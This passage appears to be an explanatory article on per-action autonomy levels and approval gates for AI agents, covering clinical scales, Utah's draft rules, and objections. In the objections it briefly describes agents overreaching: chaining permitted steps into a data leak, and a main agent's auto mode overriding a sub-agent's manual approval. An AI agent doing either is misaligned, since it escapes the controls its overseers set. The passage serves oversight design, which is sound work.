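| Gate | An analyst approves each deletion |
| Residual risk | Staff lose a genuine message; backups limit the damage |
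| Reevaluation trigger | Two genuine messages removed in a quarter, a new model, or the expiry date |

The team can also change the action instead of the approver. If the agent moves messages to a quarantine, an administrator can restore any that it removed by mistake, so Zeltser would let it handle routine removals alone. In the formula, this lowers *h* instead of raising *r*. For example, an agent might remove 300 messages a month, 1% of them by mistake. If a lost message costs $200 and an analyst catches 60% of the mistakes, the expected monthly harm is $240. If restoring a message costs $5, the harm is $15 without an analyst.

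Osmani makes a similar point about software. An agent rewriting a payment system can have a good deal of autonomy if strong tests check its work and engineers can easily undo it. An agent writing documentation should have less if nobody has a reliable source to check the text against.

### A clinical scale for single actions

In November, *From Decision Support to Delegated Clinical Action* (Liu and Liu, 2026) proposed five levels for medicine and applied them to a "task-action pair", meaning one action within one clinical task. The system gives information at A0 and advice at A1. At A2 it prepares an action that a person must authorise for that case. At A3 it acts within set bounds without case-by-case authorisation, and at A4 it manages care adaptively by itself.

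Consider a clinic's assistant for patients with high blood pressure. One patient's tablets are about to run out.

| What the assistant does | Level |
|---|---|
| Shows the doctor recent readings and test results | A0 |
| Recommends the same dose again | A1 |
| Fills in the renewal, which the doctor checks and signs | A2 |
| Reminds the patient to book a blood test, under the clinic's standing rules | A3 |
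| Adjusts the dose over the following months by itself | A4, which this clinic forbids |

The two most important boundaries are on either side of A2. Below A2, the assistant only gives information and advice, so nothing changes unless the doctor acts. Above A2, the assistant acts whether or not the doctor has seen the case. The authorisation at A2 must be explicit, informed and specific to the case, so approving 40 unread renewals with one click would not count.

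The scale describes an arrangement but doesn't determine which one a clinic should use. *Enhancing Physician Resilience to Generative AI* suggests making that choice by splitting the work into tasks and sorting them by clinical risk, ease of verification, urgency and how much they depend on the doctor's judgement. A routine renewal for a patient with stable readings is easy to check, but a renewal for a patient whose kidney results have suddenly worsened calls for a doctor's judgement. The same action might therefore be A2 for the first patient and A1 for the second.

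Nonalgorithmic's *Utah tested autonomous AI. Now it writes down the rules of engagement* (2026) reports that Utah, which has let an AI system renew prescriptions, published draft legislation on November 24 that sorts such systems into three classes. An "assistive" system takes no clinical action until a licensed provider decides. A "directive" system acts first, under an approved written protocol, and an "integrated autonomous" system diagnoses, treats or prescribes without meaningful review. The classes apply to whole systems, so one that waits for a provider's signature on some renewals and issues others under a protocol could fall into two of them.

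Liu and Liu apply similar reasoning to robots in a companion paper, *Governing Embodied AI in Clinical Care* (2026). A robot that moves patients in bed would need proof that it usually succeeds. Staff would also need to be able to detect a failure, interrupt it, and reverse or treat its effects, and the possible harm would need to have a limit. Liu and Liu call for independent tests of both approaches, including tests of whether different people would assign the same level.

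### Objections to levels for actions

**Harmless steps can add up to a harmful course.** An agent might have permission to read a customer list, write a summary and post to a shared page that outsiders can see. Each action is within its level, but together they leak the list. Small errors also accumulate. If each of 50 steps has a 1% chance of going wrong, the chance of at least one error is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰, or about 39%. Limits on totals help in some cases, such as a monthly cap that stops an agent from splitting a large payment into ten small ones. Preventing the leak requires a check on the whole sequence of actions, and Turan treats such checks as a separate line of research.

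**The same action can be safe or dangerous.** Anthropic notes that uploading code is routine if it goes to the team's private store and a leak if it goes to a public one, so its reviewer model now checks the destination. *Same Operation, Different Permission* (2026) tests safety filters on 40 scenarios, each with four different sets of permissions. A rule based only on the kind of action must give the same answer all four times. Adding context solves this but makes the table longer, since five kinds of action in four contexts need 20 entries.

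Software also has to recognise which kind an action belongs to. Yan tested a model that sorted tools by their names and descriptions. When Yan simulated rules forbidding each kind of action, the rules failed to block 14% of the tools that belonged to a forbidden kind. The human raters, though, agreed closely on what each tool does, scoring 0.88 for agreement, where 1 is perfect. Turan's three raters, AI models playing different reviewers, scored only 0.52 on whether actions were risky. The two scores aren't strictly comparable, but they suggest that "this tool deletes things" is a better basis for a rule than "this tool is dangerous".

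**Sub-agents make it unclear who approved an action.** According to *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), a main agent in auto mode overrides the permission mode of any sub-agent it starts. An email sub-agent that a team had set to Manual could therefore send messages that only a model had reviewed. One remedy is to give the action of starting another agent its own level. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) does this by reserving its top level for agents that can pass limited authority to others.

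The objection with the best evidence is that people may not use a table well. Yan asked 35 of the participants to set rules in advance for spending, sending or publishing, deleting, and private information. Each rule could be "allow", "ask" or "never", and participants chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules. This group stopped 39.6% of the overreaching actions, 20 percentage points less than people who were asked to approve each action.

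Of the 148 overreaching actions that went ahead, people had approved 133 when the software asked, so automatic permission was not the main cause. People with rules approved 67% of the overreaching actions they were shown, compared with 40% in the group without rules. Part of that gap exists because "never" rules had already blocked some actions, but the approval rate is still 58% if those are counted as refusals. Perhaps people who have written rules feel protected by them.

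The rules were also very broad. "Never spend money" would have blocked both the airport ride, which the task required, and the lounge pass, which it didn't, so "ask" was a sensible choice. An office could write a narrower rule, such as "pay known suppliers up to $500", which settles more cases in advance. Yan didn't test rules like that, or rules written by a specialist for everyone else. It seems wise for someone who knows the work to write the table and for software to enforce it, so that most staff never have to read it. Zeltser suggests starting with only two or three rows.

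### When one number is enough

A single level works well if the agent has only one kind of action that matters. *Autonomy Reshapes How Personalization Affects Privacy Concerns and Trust in LLM Agents* (2025) studied an agent that wrote and sent messages for its user. In the agent's three settings, the user had to approve every message, only those that seemed to contain sensitive information, or none. Only the middle setting needs further explanation, because which messages need approval depends on how well the agent detects sensitive information.

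One number is also enough if every action has the same rule, as when an agent runs without approval on an isolated machine that holds nothing valuable.

The third case is a ceiling, like Zheng and colleagues' permission rating, which depends on how much responsibility the organisation will accept. A rule that no action may exceed Supervised is clear even for an agent with 50 tools, because an inspector can show a breach by finding a single action above the limit. The office could apply that rule to every action that sends messages or spends money, and still let the agent read its files alone.
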